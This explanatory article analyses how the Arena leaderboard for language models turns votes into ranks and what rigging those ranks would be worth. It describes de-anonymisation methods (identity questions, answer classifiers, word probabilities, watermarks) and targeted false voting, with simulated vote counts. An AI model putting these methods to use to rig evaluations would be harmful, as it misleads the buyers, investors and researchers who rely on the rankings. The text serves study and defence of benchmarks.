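# The economics of gaming human-vote leaderboards for language models

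## How a human-vote leaderboard produces a ranking

A human-vote leaderboard is a public ranking of AI models that a website computes from its visitors' choices. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. A statistical method turns these choices into one score per model, and the site lists the models in order of score. The main argument for ranking models this way instead of by a fixed exam, given by Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, is that people judge the models in ordinary use, so the ranking can pick up qualities that a prepared set of questions would miss. The ranking is also a target for manipulation, because strangers supply the votes, the competing companies decide which models to enter, and a high place is worth money. The cost of moving a model up the list depends on how the site turns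 votes into ranks.

### Arena

Arena is the largest of these sites. It began in early 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at UC Berkeley's Sky Computing Lab that a group called LMSYS ran at first. It moved to its own website in September 2024 (LMSYS, *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena*, 2024). The researchers turned it into a company in April 2025, when the site had about a million visitors a month (McKay, *Chatbot Arena Rebrands as LMArena, Becomes a Company*). The company traded as LMArena until 28 January 2026, when it became Arena. Papers about the site use all three names.

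By the end of June 2026, Arena had more than 10 million monthly users and had collected over 82 million votes. It was also selling evaluations to AI companies and other businesses. Each leaderboard uses only some of those votes. On 22 November, the main text leaderboard covered 427 models and used 9,241,799 votes (Arena, 2026). Other leaderboards rank models that search the web, make images or build websites, mostly by the same method. One exception is the leaderboard for agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with software tools. Arena computes it from signals such as whether the user marked the task a success, instead of pairwise votes.

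Many similar sites have appeared since 2024, some of them tiny by comparison. For example, Pax Historia, a website for playing alternative-history games, shows players two pieces of AI-written game content side by side without naming the models. According to its *Pax Arena Methodology*, it ranks the models with the same statistical method that Arena uses.

### From a prompt to a vote

In Arena's battle mode, a visitor enters a prompt, and the site draws two models and shows their answers side by side as Model A and Model B. Any follow-up messages go to the same two models. The visitor can vote for either answer, call it a tie or reject both as bad (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026, *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*). The site reveals the models' names immediately after the vote and draws a new pair for the next round. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast before the names appear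 count towards the ranking. Visitors can choose which two models to compare in a separate mode, but votes cast there don't affect the leaderboard.

Visitors don't choose which models appear in a battle. Under the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, each publicly available model typically has the same chance of selection, though the company reserves the right to adjust the odds. Some battles include unreleased models that their makers are testing under code names. Every battle must include at least one public model, and at least a fifth of battles must involve only public models. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* that, with over 190 models on the site at the time, each appeared in about 1% of battles.

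In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from a second source. It had been turning 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into battles, and it added those results to the ranking. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records two biases in these votes. People favoured the answer on the left, and a model had an advantage if the earlier replies in the chat came from a model by the same maker. Arena now estimates both effects and removes them from the scores.

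Arena discards some votes before calculating the ranking. When it tightened its filters in July 2025, removing very common prompts eliminated around 10% of votes. Another filter, for chats in which the user tried to learn a model's identity, removed less than 4%. A newly released model needs at least 1,000 votes, and usually gets more, before Arena adds it to the public list. If users cast those votes before the model's release, while it had a code name, Arena marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes have come in.

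### From votes to scores

The calculation rests on the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each competitor a single number for its strength, R, and makes the chance of a win depend on the two strengths:

P(A beats B) = e^R_A / (e^R_A + e^R_B)

Arena reports strengths on a scale that chess players know from the Elo rating system. One unit of R becomes 400/ln 10, or about 174 points, and in terms of the published scores s the formula turns into

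P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((s_B − s_A)/400))

Two models with equal scores should each win half of their battles against each other, and a model with a 400-point lead should have ten-to-one odds of winning. The predictions depend only on the differences between scores. Adding 100 points to every model's score would not change any prediction, so a score of 1500 is meaningful only relative to the other scores.

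The formula also allows comparisons between models that have rarely been paired. If A beats B 60% of the time, the odds are 1.5 to 1 and the gap is about 70 points. If B also beats C 60% of the time, the formula puts A about 141 points above C and predicts that A would win 69% of their battles. Actual votes may not match this prediction. People might prefer A's answers to B's for one reason and B's to C's for another, in which case a single number per model would describe their preferences badly.

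In its first months, Arena used online Elo, which updates the scores one vote at a time, as chess federations do. After each battle, the winner gains points and the loser loses the same number, with more points changing hands if the win was a surprise. With a step size of 4, a model that had an even chance of winning gains 2 points for a win, while a model that had a 90% chance gains only 0.4. The result depends on the order of the votes, and the latest ones weigh most. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil (2024) point out in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* that such a score never settles, however many votes come in. Giving recent results more weight makes sense for chess players, whose ability changes with practice and age, but a fixed version of a language model doesn't change, so there is little reason to discount the older votes.

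Arena switched to a joint fit in December 2023, according to Michigan Engineering's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025). The fit uses all the votes at once to find the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. In the version Min and colleagues describe, a tie counts as one win for each model. Arena has since added terms to the fit, including style control, which adjusts for the length and formatting of answers.

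Because the joint fit estimates all the scores together, a vote between two models can also change a third model's score, which matters for manipulation. Suppose A's score depends heavily on its wins over B. If B then loses several battles to C, B's score drops, A's wins over B count for less, and A's score drops too.

### How uncertain the scores are

A model's score would be slightly different if other visitors had voted, so Arena shows a margin next to each score that marks a 95% confidence interval. It used to calculate the margins by bootstrapping, which means resampling the votes many times and measuring how much the scores changed. Since July 2025 it has used a formula that gives nearly the same margins with far less computing.

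For a model that meets opponents of about its own strength, n votes estimate R with a standard error of roughly 2/√n, which gives a 95% margin of about 680/√n points. This fits the full text table that Arena published in autumn 2026 quite well. The model in first place had 4,273 votes and a margin of 10 points, and the second had 20,779 votes and a margin of 5. By the same rule, a margin of 1 point would take over 460,000 votes, more than twice as many as any model in the table had.

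New models start with few votes and retired ones stop collecting them, so vote counts are always uneven. University of Michigan researchers consider this a weakness of Arena's method, according to Michigan Engineering. They compared several ranking systems and found that Bradley–Terry could be accurate, but only when comparisons were spread evenly across models. Otherwise, a new model might look stronger than it was. They preferred Glicko, a rating system from competitive video gaming.

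The same month, Arena began giving more weight in the fit to kinds of battles that appear rarely. If voters followed the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, uneven counts would only make the scores less precise. They probably follow it only roughly, so the scores also depend on which opponents each model has faced. The reweighting should bring the scores closer to what an even schedule of battles would have produced, so it seems a reasonable answer to most of the objection. However, it cannot replace missing votes, and Arena acknowledges that it widens the margins.

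### How scores become ranks

Until November 2025, models whose intervals overlapped could share a rank. That month, Arena announced the present rule, which gives each model its own rank, strictly by score. On 22 November 2026, for example, Google's Gemini 4 Neon and Meta's Muse Wonder both showed a score of 1,512, and Arena listed them third and fourth.

The leaderboard now shows this uncertainty in its own column, the rank spread. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own. Its worst possible rank is one plus the number of other models whose interval reaches above the bottom of its own. The leader in the autumn table scored 1526 ± 10, an interval from 1516 to 1536. The next two models' intervals reached up to 1527 and 1517, both above the bottom of the leader's, so either model might be better. The fourth model's interval stopped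 at 1513, so the leader's rank spread was 1 to 3.

Arena treats two models as tied if their rank spreads overlap, which is a generous definition. The fourth model in that table had a spread of 3 to 10, so it tied with the leader, whose spread also included third place, even though their score intervals did not overlap. Comparing scores and margins is a better way to tell whether one model is ahead of another.

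### Why a few points can be worth many places

Hays and colleagues noted in March 2026 that the first-ranked model on Arena beat the twentieth about 58% of the time, so voters preferred the lower-ranked model in roughly two battles out of five. Under the rating formula, that win rate corresponds to a gap of 400 × log10(0.58/0.42), or about 56 points. By autumn the gap had narrowed to 39 points, with first place at 1526 and twentieth at 1487.

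| Lead in points | Expected wins per 1,000 battles (a tie counts as half) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 501 |
| 5 | 507 |
| 20 | 529 |
| 39 | 556 |
| 56 | 580 |
| 100 | 640 |
| 400 | 909 |

A 5-point lead means a win rate of about 50.7%, or seven more wins per thousand battles than an even split. That difference is too small to notice by using the two models. Measuring it directly would take about 19,000 votes between them, and most pairs on Arena have only tens or hundreds. The joint fit is more precise because it also uses each model's results against all other models, but its margins of error are typically 3 to 10 points, so it still cannot reliably rank closely rated models.

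Many models have similar scores, so a small gain can move a model up many places. In the autumn table, the eighteen models from 33rd to 50th place had scores between 1476 and 1471. If the model in 50th had gained 5 points and the other scores had not changed, it would have passed about fifteen competitors. A Moonshot model in 24th place, with just under 4,000 votes and a margin of 10 points, had a rank spread of 9 to 50. Near the bottom of the table, where the scores of old models are further apart, 28 points separated 416th place from 417th, so a 5-point gain would not have changed the lower model's rank.

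How much a point matters depends on where a model ranks. The scores at the top can be as close as those in the middle, particularly on single-subject leaderboards. On the software and IT leaderboard, the leader had 1,549 points and the runner-up had 1,548 on 22 November (Arena, 2026).

A company with a model in one of these crowded stretches needs only a few points to move up, and it can get them in four ways without building a better model. Because the votes come from strangers, someone can cast false ones for the company's model or against its rivals. The company can test many unreleased versions under code names and submit only the one that scored best, a practice called selective submission. It can enter extra models in the public contest, including copies, to get more chances at a lucky score. Or it can tune a model to whatever Arena's visitors tend to vote for, whether or not the answers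 become more useful.

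## What a higher rank is worth, and to whom

Each of these four methods costs something, if only staff time and the risk of exposure. Whether it pays depends on what the extra places bring in:

expected gain = q × (value of the new rank − value of the old rank) − C − p × L

Here q is the chance that the attempt works, C is its cost, p is the chance that other people find out, and L is the loss if they do. The value of a rank is probably the hardest term to estimate, and it depends on who wants it. A company may want customers or investors, while a trader may have bet on who comes first. Arena also has a stake, because it sells evaluations to the companies it ranks.

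### Customers

People often claim that a high rank brings customers, but usually without giving a number. In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) write that leaderboards increasingly shape which models people adopt, citing other people's reports. Their own experiments test how stable rankings are, not how they affect sales. TechCrunch credits Arena with "influencing funding, launches, and PR cycles" in its description of a March 2026 podcast episode, *The PhD students who became the judges of the AI industry*, but also gives no measurement.

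Providers' advertising is somewhat better evidence of what a rank is worth. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, argue that press releases and company blog posts have largely replaced peer-reviewed papers as the main place where people compare models. Companies choose which results to highlight there, and they presumably pick ones they expect to persuade someone, though they could be wrong about that. Arena publishes separate leaderboards, so a provider whose model is ninth overall may still have a first place to announce.

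Some leaderboard readers are business customers. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026), a paper on who pays for AI benchmarks and who benefits, discusses companies that rely on benchmark claims when they buy and deploy AI. But a careful buyer has good reason not to rely on a single score. Gans (2026) argues in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence* that providers should report performance by task category, so that each organisation can reweight the results for its own work.

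Suppose voters prefer model A to model B in 60% of coding battles and 45% of battles about documents. If the public battles are split evenly between the two, A wins 52.5% overall and ranks higher. But for a firm that spends nine-tenths of its time on documents and the rest on coding, A would win only 46.5%, so the firm should buy B.

Practitioners seem to be aware of the problem. *More than Marketing?* (2024), a study of what benchmarks tell people who work with AI, counted 18 mentions of discrepancies between benchmarks and real-world performance. Nick Heiner of the data company Surge AI made a similar point in a talk summarised by the conference organiser AI Engineer (2026), citing the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, whose preferred models did not match Arena's ranking.

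Buyers who can run their own tests will probably treat a rank as little more than a reason to shortlist a model. The rank should matter more to people who never test models, such as someone choosing a chatbot subscription after reading a news story. If so, moving from second place to first, or from eleventh into a published top ten, could be worth much more than moving from 34th to 33rd.

The sums could still be large enough to tempt a provider. If a company sells $1 billion of model access a year, and a better rank increases its sales by 0.1% for three months, until newer models overtake it, the company gains $250,000 in revenue. The 0.1% is an assumption, and the true figure could be ten times larger or close to zero.

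Comparing the sales of models that finish a point apart would help show whether rank itself attracts customers, because the order of such models is largely luck. If the one listed first then gained more customers across many such pairs, its rank would be the likely cause. Comparing high-ranked with low-ranked models would not show this, because better models should attract more customers even if nobody looked at the ranking. Providers have the sales data needed to compare near-ties.

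### Investors

The evidence that rank brings in capital has the same weakness. TechCrunch's line about funding is an assertion, and a company with a strong model would find it easier to raise money with or without a leaderboard. Economists have begun to study the connection between benchmarks and funding, as in *Benchmark Mineability and the Financing of AI Innovation* (Chan, 2026), a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research.

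A high rank may be worth more in a funding round than in ordinary sales, at least to a young company. Unlike an established provider, which can show investors its revenue, a new one may have little that outsiders can check except its model. A place near the top of a well-known list is easy for investors to understand. Investors also pay all at once, so the rank only has to last until the deal closes.

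A 1% increase in valuation is enough to matter. If a company raises $100 million at a valuation of $1 billion, including the new money, it gives up 10% of its shares. At $1.01 billion it gives up 9.9%. The difference is worth about $1 million to the existing owners, four times the sales gain in the example above.

However, professional investors can try the model themselves and ask for usage figures. Investors who know that ranks are cheap to buy should discount them, which would also hurt companies that earned their rank honestly. L is also larger here, because a company that knowingly used a rigged rank to raise money could face a fraud claim as well as bad press.

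### Traders

The value of a higher rank is clearest for traders, because their contracts state the payoff in advance. A prediction market sells contracts that typically pay $1 if a stated event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 10 cents means traders put the chance at about 10%.

Prediction markets have used Arena's ranking to settle bets since at least January 2025, when Mousterou (2025) noted that Polymarket, a large prediction market, was using it for a contract on which AI model would be top at the end of that month. On 3 January, traders gave Google's Gemini an 83% chance and ChatGPT 13%.

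The amounts bet on model rankings vary widely. Accrue's *Which companies will have a #1 AI model this year?* shows $1.8 million in trades across ten contracts on which companies would have the top-scoring model during 2025. Polymarket Explorer's *Best AI model on June 20* (2026) shows $8,000 traded by 105 people, or about $76 each. Heiner spoke of millions of dollars wagered on Arena outcomes in total, while people in the industry were openly discussing how to game the ranking.

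The 20 June contract settled on a single reading of the leaderboard at noon Eastern time, so a manipulator would have needed to hold first place only at that moment. Under the looser wording of the contracts for 2025, a short spell in first place before the deadline was enough, as was a tie.

Other contracts pay only one winner. In Polymarket Explorer's *Which company has best AI model end of June?*, if two models have exactly the same score, the company whose name comes first alphabetically wins, so Google would beat xAI. Based on Arena's autumn table, a contract on the leading model would have paid in full, even though the votes could not establish that it was better than the runner-up.

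Many of the contracts also settle on scores without style control, which Arena applies by default. A visitor who looks only at the default table may therefore see a different order from the one that decides the bets. Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of December?* lists an exception, a 2025 contract that used the default scores.

Another type of contract is a bet on whether any model will reach a particular score by the end of 2026. A change in how Arena sets the scale could decide the result without any model getting better, which makes this an odd thing to bet on. Trading was also thin. Accrue's *Will any AI model reach ___ Overall Arena Score by December 31?* shows $95,000 in total trades but only $38 in the latest 24 hours. It also shows $17,000 in liquidity, a measure of the money available to trade against.

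Liquidity limits what a manipulator can win, because a large order pushes up the price. Suppose a trader buys 20,000 shares at an average of 10 cents, for $2,000, and false votes raise the chance of winning from 10% to 50%. The shares are then worth $10,000 on average, an expected gain of $8,000 before paying for the votes. In a market as thin as the one on scores, it might be difficult to buy even that many without moving the price. The group with $1.8 million in trading volume could absorb larger orders, although that figure covers ten contracts and counts a share again each time someone resells it.

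So a trader's gains are probably modest compared with what a provider might make. But a trader needs no model, has no brand to protect and can bet against a company as easily as for it, which makes L small. Traders may therefore be the most willing to try false votes, at least where the votes cost less than a few thousand dollars.

Some people could profit without casting any votes. A provider that tests an unreleased model on Arena may learn before other traders that the model is likely to come first, and so may Arena's staff.

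### Arena

Arena's revenue has grown very quickly. It launched its paid evaluation service in September 2025, according to *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. The service uses votes and other feedback from Arena's visitors to analyse in detail how a model performs. Its annualised revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, was over $30 million by January 2026 and $100 million by June, according to Constantin's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026).

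Investors have paid steadily more for a share of Arena. Sacra, an investment research firm, records a first round of $100 million in May 2025. Reuters reported that the valuation had tripled in about eight months by the January 2026 round. HedgeCo, a financial news site, reported an October round of $200 million in *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

| Round | Raised | Valuation | Annualised revenue |
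|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | $100 million | about $0.6 billion (implied by Reuters) | paid service not yet launched |
| January 2026 | $150 million | $1.7 billion | over $30 million |
| October 2026 | $200 million | $3.1 billion | over $100 million |

Arena's revenue is the best available evidence that companies will pay for its analysis, but it doesn't show how much they would pay for a higher rank. A developer might buy the analysis to climb the leaderboard or to find out what its users dislike, and the total doesn't separate the two. It also includes sales to businesses that don't make models.

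Arena relies on developers partly because a public ranking is hard to charge for. *The Benchmark Ceiling* describes a good benchmark as a public good. One person's use leaves no less for others, and it is hard to exclude people who don't pay. Businesses, regulators and researchers all benefit, but each can wait for someone else to cover the cost. The paper concludes that there will be too few good benchmarks without public funding or a joint effort by the industry. Arena gets around this by giving the ranking away and selling the detail behind it. Developers have the most at stake in the result, so they are unsurprisingly among the buyers.

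Arena has a conflict of interest because it ranks companies that pay it and would lose money if a large customer left over a poor result. TechCrunch asked Arena's founders how they could build a neutral benchmark when the ranked companies were also their backers.

The word "backers" needs some care. Cooley's *LMArena Secures $150 Million Series A* (2026) lists venture capital firms and the University of California's investment office as the January investors, with no AI developer among them. Cooley was Arena's law firm for the deal, so its list is probably reliable. The developers' influence therefore seems to come mainly from being customers.

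However, the leaderboard's operator is indirectly linked to two of the companies it ranks, because they have shareholders in common. Lightspeed and Khosla Ventures led the operator's October round together. Lightspeed has also invested in Anthropic, and Khosla was an early investor in OpenAI.

Arena presents neutrality as its main product. According to IT之家, the company argued in its October funding announcement that fixed tests fail once models can tell they are being tested, and that the world needs a neutral third party to check how AI behaves in real use. This position makes fairly good commercial sense, because a developer benefits from advertising a first place only if other people trust the ranking. If Arena sold places and people found out, the ranking would be worth little to any of its customers, including the buyer.

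Concern for its reputation doesn't always keep a rating business honest. Credit-rating agencies, which earn fees from the companies whose bonds they rate, also depended on being trusted, yet before the 2008 financial crisis they gave top grades to mortgage securities that later collapsed. Arena is in a better position in one respect, because it would be hard for it to give a customer first place outright. Its ranks come from strangers' votes and a statistical method that it has largely described in public.

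Arena decides how often each model appears, which votes to discard, what to adjust scores for and how much private testing to allow. Any of these choices could favour large customers, even if nobody falsifies a number or intends to favour them.

The conflict probably affects some kinds of gaming more than others. False votes from outsiders bring Arena no revenue and damage the data it sells, so it has good reason to stop them. It has less incentive to limit heavy private testing, because the developers that test the most versions are also likely to be good customers. Sacra notes that Arena's revenue depends on how actively AI labs test and release models. A strict limit on testing might make the ranking fairer, but it could also reduce Arena's sales.

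## Recognising an anonymous model by its answers

A trader or provider who wants to cast false votes for a model first has to know which answers came from it. Arena hides the models' names until after the vote, mainly so that visitors judge the answer and not the brand, but this also makes cheating harder. A cheater who can't tell which of two answers came from the target model can only guess, so the target wins about half of those votes. A model near the top normally wins more than half of its battles, so guessing would slightly hurt it.

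Anonymity is weak protection because it hides only the model's name. Models differ in answer length, word choice and layout, and these traits are fairly stable. Almost every model on a leaderboard is also available elsewhere, as a paid service or a free download, so a cheater can collect as many answers from each one as they need and study them in advance. They can then work out which model wrote an answer before voting, which researchers call de-anonymisation.

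### Methods open to any visitor

The simplest way to identify an anonymous model is to ask it what it is. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) tried five questions about identity, and the best one produced a correct name more than 90% of the time from each model they list. The answers usually gave only the model's family, such as Llama, not its version. Arena has a filter for such chats, so this method is of little use there, but it would work on a site without one.

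Their second method uses ordinary questions. For each question, they collected 50 answers from each of 22 models, counted how often each word appeared, and trained a simple statistical classifier to distinguish the target model's answers from the other models'. On everyday English questions, the classifier was right 92% to 96% of the time for the seven models in their comparison, while using answer length alone gave 63% to 78%. Questions about specialist subjects such as mathematics, or in languages other than English, separated the models better. With well-chosen questions, accuracy passed 95% for most of the 22 models. The experiment cost about $440.

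This crude method works partly because Huang and colleagues trained a new classifier for every question. Each classifier only has to tell apart models' answers to one question, and a favourite example or stock phrase can be enough to identify the model. A cheater therefore has to either reuse the same questions, which a site can easily notice, or collect new samples for each new question.

Min and colleagues trained one classifier to recognise 25 models from their answers to any question. They fine-tuned a small language model on each model's answers to 4,000 questions. On new questions, its first guess was right 79% of the time, against 4% for random guessing, and the correct model was among its top five guesses 97% of the time. Halving the number of training questions lowered first-guess accuracy by only about two percentage points.

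The classifier also worked on answers taken from Arena itself, recognising 167 of 180 answers to questions from its training set and 161 of 180 answers to new ones. This test covered only three models, but it suggests that answers collected elsewhere are a good guide to those shown on Arena. A classifier that can identify every model also lets a cheater act in battles that don't include the target. However, it can't identify models released after its training, so the cheater has to keep updating it.

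Open-weight models, which anyone can download, allow another approach. A language model gives each possible next word a probability as it writes, so anyone who has the model can run a finished answer through it and see how probable each word was. The model that wrote an answer usually gives it a higher probability than other models do. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, tested this on real Arena answers, a quarter of which came from the target model. For six of seven open-weight models, more than 80% of the answers the method picked as most likely were the target's, and the seventh did slightly worse. For many of the models, about 30 tokens (words or parts of words) were nearly enough.

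Fleisig and colleagues did much worse with three GPT models, which outsiders can use only through OpenAI's service. They generated one answer to the same prompt and measured how closely its text matched the answer on Arena. Their picks were correct only 40% to 50% of the time, against 25% by chance. The low accuracy probably reflects the method more than the models. Huang and colleagues used word counts from 50 sample answers per question instead of one and recognised GPT-4o mini 96% of the time, though on a more evenly balanced test.

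### What 95% accuracy means on a live site

The chance that a flagged answer really came from the target depends on the target's share of all the answers. In Huang and colleagues' tests, the target wrote half of the answers, but on a site with 190 models it writes about one in 190. The table shows how a classifier that recognises 95% of the target's answers and wrongly flags 5% of the others would perform on 10,000 answers.

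| Target's share of answers | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 4,750 | 250 | 95% |
| 1 in 10 | 950 | 450 | 68% |
| 1 in 190 | 50 | 497 | 9% |

A method that scores 95% in a balanced test is less useful on a live site than it sounds. If the target model wrote one answer in 190, more than nine in ten of the answers flagged as its own would come from other models. Most of these mistakes would be spread across the rest of the list, so they would waste votes without helping any one rival much. A cheater could act only on the clearest matches, which would reduce false alarms but miss some of the target's battles.

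The odds are better for a model that the site is showing unusually often. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (Zhao, Rush and Goyal, 2024) describes sending 100 automated prompts to Arena in October 2024. Two Yi models, both released two days later, each wrote about one answer in ten, as in the middle row of the table. A provider would know when to expect this because it knows when its own model is in testing.

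### Newer models and close relatives

All the models in the experiments so far date from 2024 or earlier. In *InterPol*, Cho and Kim (2026) tested two models from 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, and the older GPT-4o. They first trained a small model to imitate the target, then weakened the imitation to produce near misses, and then trained a detector to tell the target's answers from the near misses and from other models' answers. Each test paired one answer from the target with one from another model. On prompts from Arena, the detector picked the target's answer 91% of the time for GPT-4o, 95% for Sonnet 4 and 100% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Using word counts instead gave 71%, 85% and 89%.

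Closely related models were harder to tell apart. The detector distinguished GPT-4o from GPT-4o mini only 74% of the time, although it distinguished Sonnet 4 from the older Sonnet 3.5 in 92% of cases. Against rivals with similar Arena scores, it was right 95% of the time for GPT-4o and 99% for Sonnet 4, but only 81% for Gemini. Every pair included the target, so these figures belong with the top row of the table and don't measure how often the detector would raise a false alarm when the target was absent, as it is in most battles.

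*Every Model Leaves a Trace* (Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues, 2026) compared eight models from different families, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. Its classifier identified the right model 81% of the time, against 12.5% by chance. Accuracy depended heavily on the task. In one set of prompts, it was 95% for arguments and advice but 36% for rewriting a given text, which leaves less room for a model's own habits. The lower accuracy on rewriting does little to protect Arena, because a cheater there chooses the prompt.

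Modarres and colleagues also had a language model paraphrase the answers in full, then removed the formatting, capital letters and punctuation. Accuracy fell to 56%, still more than four times chance. If a site disguised its answers this way, its visitors would be judging the paraphraser's writing as well as the model's, which would distort the ranking.

*Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?* (2026) reports that a trained classifier identified Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral Large with F1 scores between 0.945 and 1. F1 accounts for both missed answers and false alarms, and a score of 1 means no errors. This task was much easier than identifying models on Arena, because the classifier had only a few models to tell apart and read only political analysis.

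The best evidence on 2026 models comes from a method that needs no training. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, gave a language model a single story, news article or opinion piece and asked which model had written it. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the correct company for 99.8% of texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. Its accuracy was only 35% for texts by eight other companies' models, and it named the exact version for just one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026.

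The exact version matters to a cheater because a company may have many models on the leaderboard, and a vote for an old one does little for its best one, even if the bet is on the company. Fable 5.2 had no list of candidates and no samples to compare. A cheater could supply both and would probably get better results, but Desai and colleagues did not test this.

Some newer models are hard to recognise because they write like another company's models. The three strongest models in the study attributed at least 89% of texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 to Claude. Desai and colleagues connect this to reports that some companies train their models on Claude's answers. A cheater who relied on this method to vote for Claude would often vote for Kimi by mistake.

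A 2026 model's answers clearly show which company made it, at least for the three biggest American developers. It is still an open question whether an outsider can reliably pick out one current version among the hundreds of models on Arena.

### Image leaderboards

Image generators are even easier to identify. For *Identifying Models Behind Text-to-Image Leaderboards*, Naseh, Peng and colleagues (2026) took 280 prompts from Artificial Analysis, a site that ranks image generators by votes, and generated 30 images per prompt with each of 22 models. They used standard software to turn each image into a list of numbers describing its content and style. For each prompt, they averaged each model's numbers and attributed a test image to the model with the nearest average. The method was right 91% of the time, and 100% of the time on 30 prompts chosen because the models' images differed most.

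They also report 99% accuracy at deciding whether an image came from one particular model. This appears to be the earlier result counted differently. With 22 models, answering "no" every time would be right for 21 images out of 22, or 95%. Each misattributed image causes one miss and one false alarm across 22 yes-or-no questions, so if the method misattributes 9% of images, its accuracy on those questions is about 99%.

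A cheater's main obstacle is that most image leaderboards don't let visitors choose the prompt, so the cheater needs fresh samples from every model for each battle. Five images per model gave about 85% accuracy and cost around $5.40 per battle. If each of the 22 models appears equally often, the target is in one battle in eleven, so the cheater would spend about $59 on images for every battle that includes it. Rotating the prompts doesn't help the site much, according to *Text-to-Image Models Leave Identifiable Signatures* (2025), because models remain distinguishable on prompts the cheater has never seen.

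Naseh and colleagues tried to hide the models' signatures by changing the images slightly. The smallest change reduced identification accuracy from 90% to 75%, and two attempts to undo the change did not restore it. The largest change reduced accuracy to 46% but was more visible, which is a problem on a site where people vote on how images look.

### The provider's advantage

A provider that wants to promote its own model has easier options than any of these. Huang and colleagues point out that if it runs the model on its own servers, it can record every answer and check whether the one on the screen is among them. A match on a long answer is almost certainly correct, so the false alarms in the table largely disappear. The provider doesn't have to train a classifier or change the model, and nothing in the answer reveals the scheme.

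A developer can also recognise its own model's answers by using the model's word probabilities, which it has even if it doesn't share them. Zhao and colleagues tested this approach on three open-weight models. It recognised 91% to 100% of the target's answers and wrongly flagged 10% to 13% of other models' answers. Longer answers were easier to recognise.

A watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the wording, would be more reliable. In one common design, a secret key marks about half of the possible next words as favoured at each step, and the model chooses favoured words slightly more often than it otherwise would. Suppose 300-word watermarked answers contain 180 favoured words on average. Ordinary answers of that length would average about 150, and about one in 3,700 would reach 180 by chance. Readers would not notice the difference, but anyone with the key could test for it instantly.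 Companies also have honest reasons to watermark their models' output, such as helping people identify AI-written text, so a watermark would not prove that a provider had cheated.

Watermarks don't help outsiders much, because not every model has one and companies don't usually publish the details needed to read it. Someone who wants to lower the ranking of a rival's closed model therefore has to use classifiers, which make more mistakes. Open-weight models are easier to recognise, because a rival who downloads one can calculate the same word probabilities as its maker.

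Traders are in the weakest position unless they have help from inside a company. They don't have the records or the keys, and they would waste more of their votes on the wrong models.

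## How many votes it takes to move a model

A cheater who can recognise the target model still has to cast enough false votes to change its rank. Every estimate of that number comes from simulations, in which researchers add false votes to a copy of the large sets of real votes Arena has published, recalculate the scores and count how many places the target has moved. None of the researchers tried this on the live site, where it would have distorted a ranking that other people use.

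### Voting only when the target appears

In targeted voting, the cheater votes for the target whenever it appears and skips all other battles. Huang and colleagues simulated this on 1,670,250 real votes, using a platform that Arena's team shared with them. They assumed the cheater's detector was right 95% of the time. They counted the false votes and the interactions, which are all the prompts the cheater submitted, whether or not a vote followed.

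| Move | Votes the model already had | False votes | Interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd to 1st (Gemini 1.5 Pro, experimental version) | 20,071 | 696 | 45,000 |
| 3rd to 1st (GPT-4o) | 77,509 | 1,668 | 110,000 |
| 5th to 4th (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 47,703 | 322 | 18,000 |
| 5th to 1st (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 47,703 | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 125th (LLaMA 13B) | 2,443 | 381 | 24,000 |
| 129th to 79th (LLaMA 13B) | 2,443 | 1,304 | 85,000 |

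The cheater submits about 65 prompts for every vote because the target seldom appears. If a site draws 129 models equally often, each is in 2 of every 129 battles, or about 1.6%. Over 45,000 interactions, that is about 698 battles, which nearly matches the 696 votes in the table.

This close match suggests that the published counts leave out false alarms. A detector that wrongly flagged 5% of the other battles would trigger over 2,000 extra votes while moving a model from second place to first. Those votes would probably not stop the model from rising. When the simulated cheater picked a random winner in every battle without the target, moving Claude from fifth to first took 192,000 interactions, slightly fewer than when it abstained from those battles. But a real cheater with this detector can expect to cast about four times as many votes as the table shows.

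Lower detector accuracy did not matter much either. Lifting LLaMA 13B by 50 places took 1,246 votes and 80,000 interactions with a perfect detector, and 1,383 votes and 100,000 interactions with one that was right 90% of the time.

A rough rule explains why some models are so much easier to move than others. The Bradley–Terry fit settles on the score at which a model's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. Suppose a cheater adds m wins against opponents of about the target's own strength. The formula predicted that the target would win half of those battles, so it now has m/2 wins too many. Raising its strength R by one unit adds about a quarter of a predicted win per vote, or n/4 wins for a model with n votes. The score therefore has to rise by (m/2)/(n/4) = 2m/n units, which on Arena's scale is

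gain in points ≈ 350 × m/n

The gain is smaller for a model that already wins most of its battles, because the formula expected more of those wins anyway.

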